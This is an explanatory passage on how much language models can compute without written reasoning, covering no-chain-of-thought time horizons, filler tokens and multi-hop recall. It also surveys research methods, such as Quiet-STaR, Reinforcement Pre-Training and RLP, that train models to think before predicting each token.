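Researchers have estimated how long people need for exam questions and similar short problems, and tested which of them a model gets right when it must answer without writing anything first. They report the result as a no-chain-of-thought time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that the model gets right half the time under this condition. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of poetry, which would time poets as they write and then measure a model's loss on their poems.

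### From success rates to minutes

METR, a research non-profit, developed time horizons for AI agents that are free to write as much as they like while they work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks, ranging from identifying a type of file by its name (3 seconds) to greatly speeding up a program for testing share trades (8 hours). Skilled professionals attempted most of them. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so attempts of 2 and 8 minutes give a time of 4 minutes.

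For each model, the researchers then fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. One can write the curve as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h and β are the two fitted numbers. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 3 minutes and β at 1, a model would get 75% of one-minute tasks right and 20% of twelve-minute tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of 45 seconds. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

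Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for models. A model with a three-minute horizon may therefore solve half of the three-minute tasks every time and the other half never, rather than having an even chance on each one.

### Three minutes without writing

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, applied the method to immediate answers. On easy competition mathematics, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. The human times are a language model's guesses, so the figure depends on them as well as on Opus's answers.

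In June 2026, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and a large team extended this work in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and tool use. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from reasoning in writing. GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about 3 minutes, and the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days.

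Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty in reasoning tokens instead of human time. They had o3-mini, an older OpenAI model that reasons in writing, attempt each question eight times, and took the smallest number of reasoning tokens in any successful attempt. On this scale GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days (341 to 571). This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 performs 1,500 successive steps to produce its answer, because it may have memorized something that o3-mini had to work out, and written reasoning usually includes some restating and checking.

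For software tasks with written reasoning, Ward and colleagues cite a doubling time of 182 days, while the March 2025 version of Kwa and colleagues' paper gives 207. Over two years, doubling every 182 days multiplies a horizon by 16, and doubling every 373 days multiplies it by about 4. The two trends separate after GPT-4, which Ward and colleagues explain by saying that most of the gains since then have come from reasoning in writing. That explanation is plausible, but the interval for immediate answers includes 182 days, so the human-time data alone aren't enough to prove that the two rates differ. The interval for the token scale excludes 182 days but doesn't account for uncertainty in the token counts. The two trends also come from different tasks.

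### Whose three minutes?

Ward and colleagues define human time as the average time a person takes with paper, pencil and a calculator but no language model. They had measurements for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples of human times. Using only the measured times gives a doubling time of 349 days, close to the main estimate, but widens the interval to 166–1,883 days.

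Measured human times are scarce because every new benchmark needs its own study of people, as *BRIDGE* (2026) points out. It proposes inferring them from how well models do on each task, after calibrating the scale on tasks with known human times. This is cheaper, but it would be partly circular here, because researchers would be judging models against human times inferred partly from model performance.

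Even a measured time depends on who did the task. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If exam questions showed a similar gap, a three-minute question would take a specialist 10 to 36 seconds. Authors usually write about things they know well, so three minutes on these tests may correspond to much less of an author's time.

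The fitted curve also assumes that success falls steadily as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's software tasks with a more flexible curve. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a small improvement can move a model's horizon from 4 to 15 minutes. Those agents could write out their reasoning, and immediate answers may behave differently, but the results for immediate answers are irregular too. Claude Opus 4.7 did well on questions that take a person under a minute and on those that take about an hour, but badly on five-minute ones. In the main analysis, nearly all the questions above half an hour came from a single benchmark, in which models judge long records of what an AI agent did. A person probably spends much of that time reading, which a transformer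 does in parallel. Leaving out any one benchmark barely changed the overall trend.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a horizon in minutes for a model later than GPT-5.5. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview has a "much higher" horizon in mathematics with written reasoning than without, but gave no numbers. Inc. Russia describes an OpenAI study that found that models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out detailed steps. According to the study, this is partly due to changes in architecture and training, and to efforts to save computation. Because GPT-6 Astra uses looped layers, a trend fitted to earlier models may not apply to it.

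Models have abruptly improved at arithmetic. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) showed models ten solved examples and then had them answer without working. GPT-5.2 got 33.2% of four-digit multiplications right and GPT-5.5 got 98.5%. On problems with five to seven nested operations, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 99.8%. The researchers warn that selection effects may have influenced these figures, because OpenAI's interface didn't let them write the start of the model's answer. But GPT-5.5 seems to manage the multiplications that Bai and colleagues' small transformers failed to learn by ordinary training.

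Skill at multiplying without written working would hardly lengthen a time horizon of the kind Ward and colleagues measure, because their definition allows the person a calculator. A person might need two minutes to multiply two four-digit numbers on paper, but only ten seconds with a calculator. The measured length of the task therefore depends on the person's tools, even though the model does the same work in both cases.

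### Dots, counting and repeated questions

Models sometimes do better when filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, separates the question from the answer. Tests on older commercial models had found no benefit, but Greenblatt found one in recent models not trained to use filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites his result for Gemini 3 Pro and adds new results for open models. The table combines these results with some from Baherwani and colleagues.

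| Model | Task | No filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Questions that chain three facts | 18% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3 | A recalled number plus a given one | 54% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Two recalled numbers added | 21% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Last letter of a recalled name | 61% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V3 | A chain of equations | 31% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Five to seven nested operations | 46% | 57% |
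| Claude Opus 4.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 72% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | Four-digit multiplication | 33% | 31% |

Brauer and colleagues found that when DeepSeek V3 had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, its vectors encoded the first number early in the filler and the second later. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. In a simpler task, the model had to add a given number to one recalled fact. They replaced the stored vectors for the filler dots with those from a question about a different fact, and the answer to that other question rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking, so the model was using what it had computed at the dots.

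With the chain of equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers with filler dots as without them. The dots let the model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence, as one would expect from the theorems about blank tokens. Mythos Preview also gains a little from filler, and Anthropic believes the gain comes almost entirely from parallel computation.

Some of the benefit of filler does not come from calculation. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler could improve Qwen3-235B's multiplication, in prompts without solved examples, even when they kept information in the question from reaching the filler. But lists of animals or fruits cut another Qwen model's multiplication accuracy to almost zero, because the model stopped giving short answers. On multiple-choice questions, *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports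 gains of up to 12.4 percentage points from spaces, dashes and similar characters, mostly in smaller models.

Repeating the question works differently, by letting every word in the second copy draw on the entire first copy. In a single copy, the mask prevents the model from using later words when it processes earlier ones. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports clear improvements in 47 of 70 tests and no losses. But on questions from the PISA school tests, *mmPISA-bench* (2026) found that repetition helped a GPT model but not Claude Haiku.

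When a model predicts an author's page, nobody inserts dots or repeats the paragraph to give it more computation before a hard word. The author's own words may provide some of that extra computation, but only if they come after the relevant facts. Consistent with this, Brauer and colleagues found no benefit from filler placed before the question.

### Knowing two facts and not combining them

The low score for adding two recalled numbers is surprising, since anyone who knows both atomic numbers can add them in seconds. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly with filler, its vectors still encoded both numbers but not their sum, so the failure was in the addition.

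Depth matters more when a model can't look up the second fact until it has found the first. To give the last letter of the capital of Haryana, it has to find "Chandigarh" before "h". Brauer and colleagues cite earlier work in which models identified the linking name in early layers and used it in later ones. When researchers copied vectors from late layers back into earlier ones, they corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. In those cases, the model apparently had the information it needed but found the linking name too late to use it in the remaining layers.

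*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models combine facts reliably if the second step resembles those in training, and fail otherwise, even when they know each fact separately. It suggests looped layers as a remedy. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers taught Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they could succeed if one of the facts was real.

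Invented facts are useful in such tests because recall can otherwise look like reasoning. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" without using the year, because the actress and the country often occur in the same texts. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. A model can't rely on this shortcut to connect facts that no earlier text has connected, as an author with a new idea often does.

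### From one answer to a page of prose

The physicist spent three hours on a page of 530 tokens, or about 20 seconds per token. GPT-5.5's three-minute horizon is nine times that average, but the physicist didn't spread the work evenly. Suppose two of the three hours went into a calculation whose result takes up a few tokens, with none of the working on the page. If the curve with h at 3 minutes and β at 1 still held for such a long task, the model would get the result right about 2% of the time. And 530 predictions with a three-minute horizon don't add up to 26 hours of thought, because they all pass through the same few layers in parallel.

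An author may spend three minutes looking up a date that the model has stored. The model can predict the date without repeating that search, so the time the author spent doesn't show whether the model could redo three minutes of calculation. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual recall, so their horizon measures recall as well as reasoning.

Exam questions have short answers that the examiner has already settled, and they normally include everything the candidate needs besides general knowledge. When a model predicts prose, part of its loss comes from the author's free choices and from facts that only the author knew, and more thought couldn't remove that part.

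Even for settled answers, a success rate doesn't determine the loss. Suppose two models predict an answer key, and each gets half the questions right. The first gives the correct answer a probability of about one half every time, for an average loss of about 1 bit per question. The second is almost certain of the correct answer on half the questions and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 on the others, for an average loss of about 5 bits.

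The tests may also underestimate what the models can do. Ward and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, partly because answering at once may be unnatural for models trained to reason in writing, and better prompts might improve their scores. However, answering an exam question correctly differs from predicting existing text, which requires allowing for authors who got the answer wrong.

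## Models trained to think before predicting the next word

If a model's predictions are limited by too little computation per token, its loss on human text should fall when it can write out reasoning before each prediction. Since 2024, several groups have trained models to do this.

### A thought after every token

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, started from Mistral 7B, an open model that had finished its ordinary training, and trained it further on web pages in three steps:

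1. Think. After every token of the page, the model writes a short thought. It can use the text so far but not the text to come.
2. Talk. The model predicts the next token both with and without the thought, and a small extra network decides how much weight each prediction gets.
3. Learn. The model writes several thoughts at each position. Training makes a thought more likely if it raised the probability of the next few tokens of the page by more than the average thought did.

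The researchers extended all the thoughts on a page by one token in each pass, because generating them one position at a time would be very slow. A mask kept thoughts at different positions from attending to each other. For the physicist's 530-token page, 16-token thoughts would take about 16 passes instead of 8,480.

Zelikman and colleagues note that thinking gives no advantage in principle over an optimal language model. The model produces the thought from the prefix, so the thought adds no information about what the author will write. It can only reduce the part of the loss that exceeds the entropy.

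On average, the thoughts hardly improved the model's predictions. They mostly helped with tokens that were hard to predict, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. In one example, the text had reached "magnesium nitride can be", and a thought containing the start of the chemical equation helped the model predict "formed by heating the metal". Other useful thoughts contained no visible reasoning. For example, before the word "trickiest", the model wrote "to be the more difficult", a rough version of the text that followed.

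The model also got better at directly answering questions it had not been trained to answer. After training on technical web pages, its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. After training on more general web text, it reached only 8.1% and 42.6%. Zelikman and colleagues chose the technical pages because they expected more of the tokens to benefit from reasoning, and conjecture that further thought would make little or no difference for most online text.

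### Rewarding an exact match

A 16-token thought is very short compared with the hours an author may spend writing. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) let a model write up to about 8,000 tokens before each prediction. To write that many, a model as deep as Gemma 3 27B would run about 500,000 layers in sequence, compared with 62 in a single pass.

They used a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason in writing, because its developers had trained it on the output of the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The text to predict came from 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. For each prefix, the model wrote eight chains of thought, each ending in a guess at what came next. The reward was

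r = 1 if the guess matches the start of the true continuation exactly and ends where a token ends, and r = 0 otherwise.

If the solution continues with "the sum of", the guesses "the" and "the sum" both score 1, while "a sum" scores 0. Most tokens are easy to predict without thinking first, so the researchers used a much smaller model to find the positions where the next token was uncertain, and trained only on those.

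They then tested the model on 200 other problems from the same collection. The table shows how often it predicted the next token correctly. Tokens are labelled "easy", "medium" or "hard" according to how uncertain the starting model was about them, and even the easy set leaves out the most predictable tokens.

| Model | Thinks first? | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (before any training in reasoning) | No | 41.90% | 30.03% | 20.65% |
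| Starting model | No | 41.60% | 29.46% | 20.43% |
| Starting model | Yes | 3.31% | 1.66% | 1.41% |
| After reinforcement pre-training | Yes | 45.11% | 33.56% | 23.75% |

After training, the model that thought first was three to four percentage points more accurate than the starting model was when predicting immediately. It matched the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model that predicted without thinking first.

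The starting model's sharp drop in accuracy when it thought first is weak evidence that thinking is harmful. In a separate test, rewording the instructions alone raised its accuracy from 3% to 6%. The model also had to answer in an unusual format, naming a single token and including any space before it. Learning to solve problems would do little to prepare a model for this.

The improvement after training may also come partly from familiarity with how such solutions are written, since the trained model had practised on solutions from this collection and the models in the other rows had not. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained on the same text by ordinary next-token prediction. Dong and colleagues trained one, but they report only its accuracy at solving problems, which fell from 51.2% to 10.7%.

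The model's thoughts were often about the author rather than the mathematics. One prefix from a lesson on calculating the length of a vector ended with the words "go over some". The model's thoughts covered "examples", "steps" and "methods" as possible next words, how teaching materials are usually organised, and the formatting of the page. Knowledge of vectors could not determine which word came next. Words that suggest a hypothesis, such as "probably", were more than two and a half times as common in these thoughts as when the starting model solved problems.

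### Measuring the gain in bits

An exact-match reward depends only on the model's final guess, but the training loss depends on the probability of the token that actually came next. If thinking raises that probability from 1/64 to 1/4, it saves 4 bits, even if some other token is still the model's first choice. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, rewarded this saving directly:

r(c) = log p(x | prefix, c) − log p̄(x | prefix),

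where c is the thought, x is the token that came next, p is the model's probability after thinking, and p̄ is the probability from a baseline that doesn't think. The baseline is a slightly out-of-date version of the same model. After each update, its parameters move 0.1% of the way towards the current ones. A thought that misleads the model gets a negative reward. Averaged over the text, the reward equals the reduction in loss that thinking brings, compared with the baseline.

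The model could have written a different thought, so its full prediction is an average over all of them:

p(x | prefix) = Σ_c p(c | prefix) p(x | prefix, c).

Suppose a model writes one of two thoughts with equal probability, and the right token gets a probability of 1/2 after one thought and 1/32 after the other. The loss is then 1 bit or 5 bits, which averages 3 bits. If the model instead averages the two predictions, the right token gets a probability of 17/64, and the loss is about 1.9 bits. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the average reward cannot exceed the gain from combining predictions in this way. A test that uses one thought per token may therefore understate how much thinking can help.

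The training method has a weakness that follows from its formulas. At each position, the model writes 16 thoughts, and the researchers decide which to encourage by subtracting the average reward from each thought's reward. Each reward includes the same baseline, so the subtraction cancels it out. If every thought made the prediction worse, training would still encourage the least harmful ones. The reward is a good measure of whether thinking helps, but optimising it this way doesn't guarantee that thinking will help.

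The method made models better at reasoning. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, compared with 30.9% after ordinary training on the same text, even though the researchers rewarded only one randomly chosen token in each document. In another experiment, a model trained this way scored 43.4%, compared with 38.0% after ordinary training that used as much computation and 35 times as much text. The results depended heavily on how long the thoughts could be during training. With a limit of 64 tokens, the model's average score was 11.5%, far below the 34% it scored before this training. With a limit of 2,048, it was 42.2%, and doubling the limit again added almost nothing.

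Some of this benefit disappeared with later training. A 12-billion-parameter model's score rose by more than 18 points, from 42.8% to 61.3%, but the difference shrank to less than 3 points after both versions received the same further training in reasoning. Much of the early gain may have come from skills that models normally learn later, such as working through a problem before answering. These scores also come from tests with right answers, so they don't measure how many bits the thoughts saved on human text.

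### Why the gains are modest

A gain of three or four percentage points seems small for hundreds or thousands of extra passes per token. The gain is limited partly because thinking can't remove the uncertainty in an author's free choices. The filter that Dong and colleagues used keeps many of those choices, because it selects tokens that a small model predicts with high uncertainty. In the sentence about Anna's multiplication, it would keep both her name and the product.

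The rise in accuracy on hard tokens from 20.4% to 23.8% could be a large or small share of the possible gain, depending on how many of those tokens the prefix determines. If it determines one in ten, and the rest are free choices by the author that even a perfect predictor would guess correctly only 20% of the time, the highest possible accuracy is 28%, and the rise is more than two fifths of the possible gain. If the prefix determines half, the highest possible accuracy is 60%, and the rise is less than a tenth of the possible gain.

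Weak training probably matters too. The experiment used about 256,000 prefixes (a thousand updates of 256 each), compared with the trillions of tokens in a model's original training, and accuracy was still rising with more computation when it stopped. The all-or-nothing reward also makes the hardest tokens the slowest to learn. If a token depends on a calculation that the model gets right 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time, and when they do, the model learns nothing from that position. Hatamizadeh and colleagues' reward gives partial credit when a thought makes the right token more likely.

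These experiments used small models, so they may understate the benefit of thinking before predicting, since larger models would presumably produce more useful thoughts. But testing on mathematical solutions may overstate the benefit, because they probably contain more tokens that reasoning can determine than ordinary prose does. *Quiet-STaR*'s weaker results on general web text are consistent with this. However, a good solution shows its working, so when the model has to predict a result, the preceding text usually contains the steps that lead to it, and there may be little left to work out. Thinking might help more on pages like the physicist's, which give a result and leave out the calculation, although those pages would also be harder to learn from.

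Chess gave a similar picture, since a short search barely improved predictions of most players' moves but helped more with the strongest players.

Rewarding a model for matching the meaning of a text rather than its exact words avoids some of the uncertainty. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had models think and then predict the whole next sentence, while a second model judged whether the prediction had the same meaning as the original. They found that comparing it with a single sentence was too strict, because the model might put into one sentence what the author had spread over several. The judge was therefore given several of the author's sentences and checked whether the prediction matched the beginning of that passage. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 8.1 points on a test of graduate-level science questions and 6.6 on the 2024 AIME.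 With this reward, the model doesn't have to predict whether the author wrote "examples" or "instances", but it still has to predict what the author chose to say next.

Writers' free choices probably explain why thinking helps so little on the average token, since the benefit shrinks as the text becomes less technical. They are a less convincing explanation for tokens that report the result of a calculation. To measure how much thinking helps on those tokens, researchers would have to select ones that the prefix is known to determine and, as a comparison, give an ordinarily trained model the same amount of practice on similar text.

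### Reconstructing the missing thoughts

The models in these experiments had to find useful thoughts without knowing what the author would write next. But the whole text is available during training, and explaining how someone could have reached a result is often easier than finding it. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a text as the compressed outcome of a longer process of thought, and use the full text to fill in what its author left out.

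Let X be a passage and Z the thoughts behind it. For a given preceding text, the model learns

p(Z, X) = p(Z) p(X | Z),

which corresponds to thinking first and then writing. Web pages don't come with a record of Z, so the model also learns q(Z | X), which infers thoughts from the finished passage. One network can learn both. A coin flip decides whether each training example puts the thoughts before the passage or after it, and a special marker tells the model which order to expect.

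The passage is still unknown at prediction time, so the model has to produce helpful thoughts by itself. In the physicist example, a model without the notebook had narrowed the result down to 64 equally likely numbers, for a loss of 6 bits. If the model writes correct working a quarter of the time and otherwise does no better, its combined probability for the right number is about 26%, and its loss is 1.9 bits. It would need to write correct working every time to bring the loss to zero.

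In the first experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read mathematical web text about eight sentences at a time and wrote out the background knowledge and reasoning that its authors had left unstated. The researchers trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the text together with these thoughts, then tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. They trained every version of the model on the same number of tokens, 8 billion.

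| Training text | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of original text, repeated | 5.74% |
| 8 billion tokens of original text, without repeats | 11.18% |
| Paraphrases with added reasoning | 19.36% |
| Original text with inferred thoughts | 25.38% |

The rise from 5.7% to 25.4% is relative to training on repeated text. Training on the inferred thoughts also did better than training on much more new text. But GPT-4o-mini was far more capable than TinyLlama, and the paraphrases it wrote account for about 70% of the improvement, so TinyLlama may have been learning largely from a model that was better at math. The remaining six points are better evidence that placing thoughts beside the passages they explain helps.

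The second experiment reduced the dependence on a stronger model. GPT-4o-mini supplied thoughts for an initial 240 million tokens, and after that TinyLlama wrote its own, in a loop:

1. For each passage, the model uses q to write four candidate thoughts.
2. Each candidate gets the weight w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X).
3. The researchers pick one candidate at random, in proportion to the weights.
4. They train a new model on the passages with the chosen thoughts, and the new model writes the thoughts for the next round.

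Thoughts that give away the answer get low weights. Suppose a passage states that Anna's product is 4,042. The candidate "the answer will be 4,042" makes the passage certain, but it is an unlikely thought to have before doing the calculation. If p(Z) is 0.001, p(X | Z) is 1 and q(Z | X) is 0.5, the weight is 0.002. A candidate that works through the multiplication might have a p(Z) of 0.02, a p(X | Z) of 0.8 and a q(Z | X) of 0.2, for a weight of 0.08. The loop would choose the second candidate 40 times as often as the first.

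Accuracy on MATH improved for three rounds, or four when the researchers briefly trained each model on MATH problems before testing it. Performance on the school problems in GSM8K got worse from round to round when the researchers gave the models only a few solved examples, but it stayed better than that of models trained only on the original text. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematical text weakened the models' understanding of ordinary language.

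The inferred thoughts are plausible explanations of a text, but they needn't resemble what its author thought. One of the web pages introduces principal component analysis, a way of summarising data, in clumsy everyday language. GPT-4o-mini supplied a tidy account of the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix and a formula called the Rayleigh quotient, which the author may never have considered. Its instructions were to include derivations and background knowledge, not false starts. Ruan and colleagues also call the inferred thoughts "myopic", because each explains one passage rather than the plan of a whole paper. If the physicist wrote the first sentence last, a thought placed just before that sentence can't reproduce the order of writing. That may not matter for prediction, provided the thought leads to the same words.

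### Thoughts that are gone at prediction time

Higher scores on mathematics problems don't prove that a model predicts text better, and Ruan and colleagues' inferred thoughts did not lower the loss on mathematical web text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, got a different result on ordinary web pages. They worked with 200 million tokens of text and a 300-million-parameter model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model split each page at up to 32 places and wrote a rationale at each split, leading from the text before it to the text after it. This produced a much longer document, which the researchers call a megadoc.

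Training on these documents lowered the loss on other web pages by up to 1.8 times as much as training on the original text did. The improvement was even larger on long computer science papers. The researchers measured the loss on plain text without rationales, so the model made these predictions in the usual single pass per token.

The gains may have causes other than reasoning. When Kim and colleagues paraphrased each page 32 times and joined the paraphrases into one long document, without rationales, the benefit was equivalent to having 1.64 times as much text, compared with 1.48 times when the paraphrases were kept separate. Long documents also let the researchers train for about five times as many steps before the model began to memorise its data. The rationales also came from a stronger model, as they did in Ruan and colleagues' first experiment. Kim and colleagues doubt that the small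 model was only catching up with its teacher, because a student five times as large gained even more.

This is also amortisation, with a stronger model doing the compute-intensive reasoning. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) aims for the same effect by training a model with thoughts, then returning it to ordinary one-pass prediction in a final stage. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports that generated thoughts also make training more efficient at a larger scale, up to 100 billion training tokens. A model trained in these ways may better recognise what usually follows from what, but it has no more serial depth than before.

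### Rewarded for being right

Current reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought mainly from problems whose answers a program can check. The chains can be long enough to rival an author's effort, at least in serial steps. Li and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens per problem in their tests. For a model with the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, that is about 2 million successive layers, while the physicist's brain went through roughly a million neural steps in three hours. The units are as hard to compare as before, but the enormous difference between one forward pass and an afternoon's work has gone. (In total arithmetic, the model would still use more than 5,000 times less than the middle estimate for the physicist.)

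Training selects these chains of thought for their results, not for their resemblance to human thought. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* shows the effect of this selection in a simple case, where a model reads 50 bits and has to determine whether the number of 1s is even or odd. A quarter of its training examples give a running result for each bit before the answer, and the rest give only the answer.

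After ordinary training, the model reproduces this mixture. It writes out the running results a quarter of the time and is then right. Otherwise it guesses, and is right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore

25% + 75% × 50% = 62.5%.

If developers now reward correct answers, the examples with working gain ground, because they are right twice as often. They make up 25 out of every 62.5 correct answers, or 40%. A model trained to reproduce its own correct answers will show its working 40% of the time in the next round, then 57%, 73% and 84%. If p is the share with working, each round doubles the odds:

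p / (1 − p) → 2p / (1 − p).

In the experiments, accuracy, measured with the models always choosing their most likely token, rose from chance to 100%, and the typical answer grew from 1 token to 50. A shallow transformer can count the 1s in parallel, so depth did not prevent the models from answering immediately. But they would have needed far too many examples to learn to count this way from answers alone.

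The rewarded model is better at the task but worse at predicting its training text. Three quarters of the examples give the answer immediately. A model that predicts this accurately has an average loss of 0.8 bits on whether working comes next, while one that gives working a 99% probability has an average loss of 5 bits. The rewarded model still writes steps it learned from the examples, but the reward changed how often it uses them. Christiano had asked whether a predictor's most useful thinking would happen internally or in copied human steps. Here it clearly happens in the copied steps, selected because they work.

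Training a model for results can leave its ability to predict human text intact, while its chains of thought serve another purpose. The starting model in Dong and colleagues' experiment had already learned to write long chains of thought in the style of DeepSeek-R1. When it predicted without thinking first, it was right 41.6% of the time on the easy tokens, almost the same as the 41.9% of the model it was built from. Its accuracy collapsed only when it thought before predicting.

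Longer thinking doesn't reliably help newer models predict either. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models on artificial sequences. Limiting the larger model, Pro, to 128 tokens of thought often made its predictions worse. But the smaller model, Flash, often predicted better with thinking switched off, sometimes by a wide margin. The paper tentatively suggests that Flash's written reasoning was faulty and that its internal vectors had already picked up the pattern.

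Some developers are also moving the earlier stages of training away from copying. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, first trained Llama-3-8B on web text into which a stronger model had inserted thoughts. They then had it write its own thoughts and a continuation, and rewarded it if a judge model found the continuation close enough in meaning to the original, so the human text was still the standard. After further training on mathematics problems, it averaged 38% on a set of reasoning tests, compared with 12% for a model that had skipped the earlier stages. In another of their methods, the judge compares the author's continuation with a rewritten version and several attempts by the model, and rewards whichever is best. Tan and colleagues expect the model's own attempts to win more often as it improves, and they don't always want it to match the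 original.

Training for correct answers could even make predictions worse where an author made a mistake. If the physicist missed a factor of two and printed the wrong result, a model trained this way might redo the calculation, find the correct value and give the printed one almost no probability.
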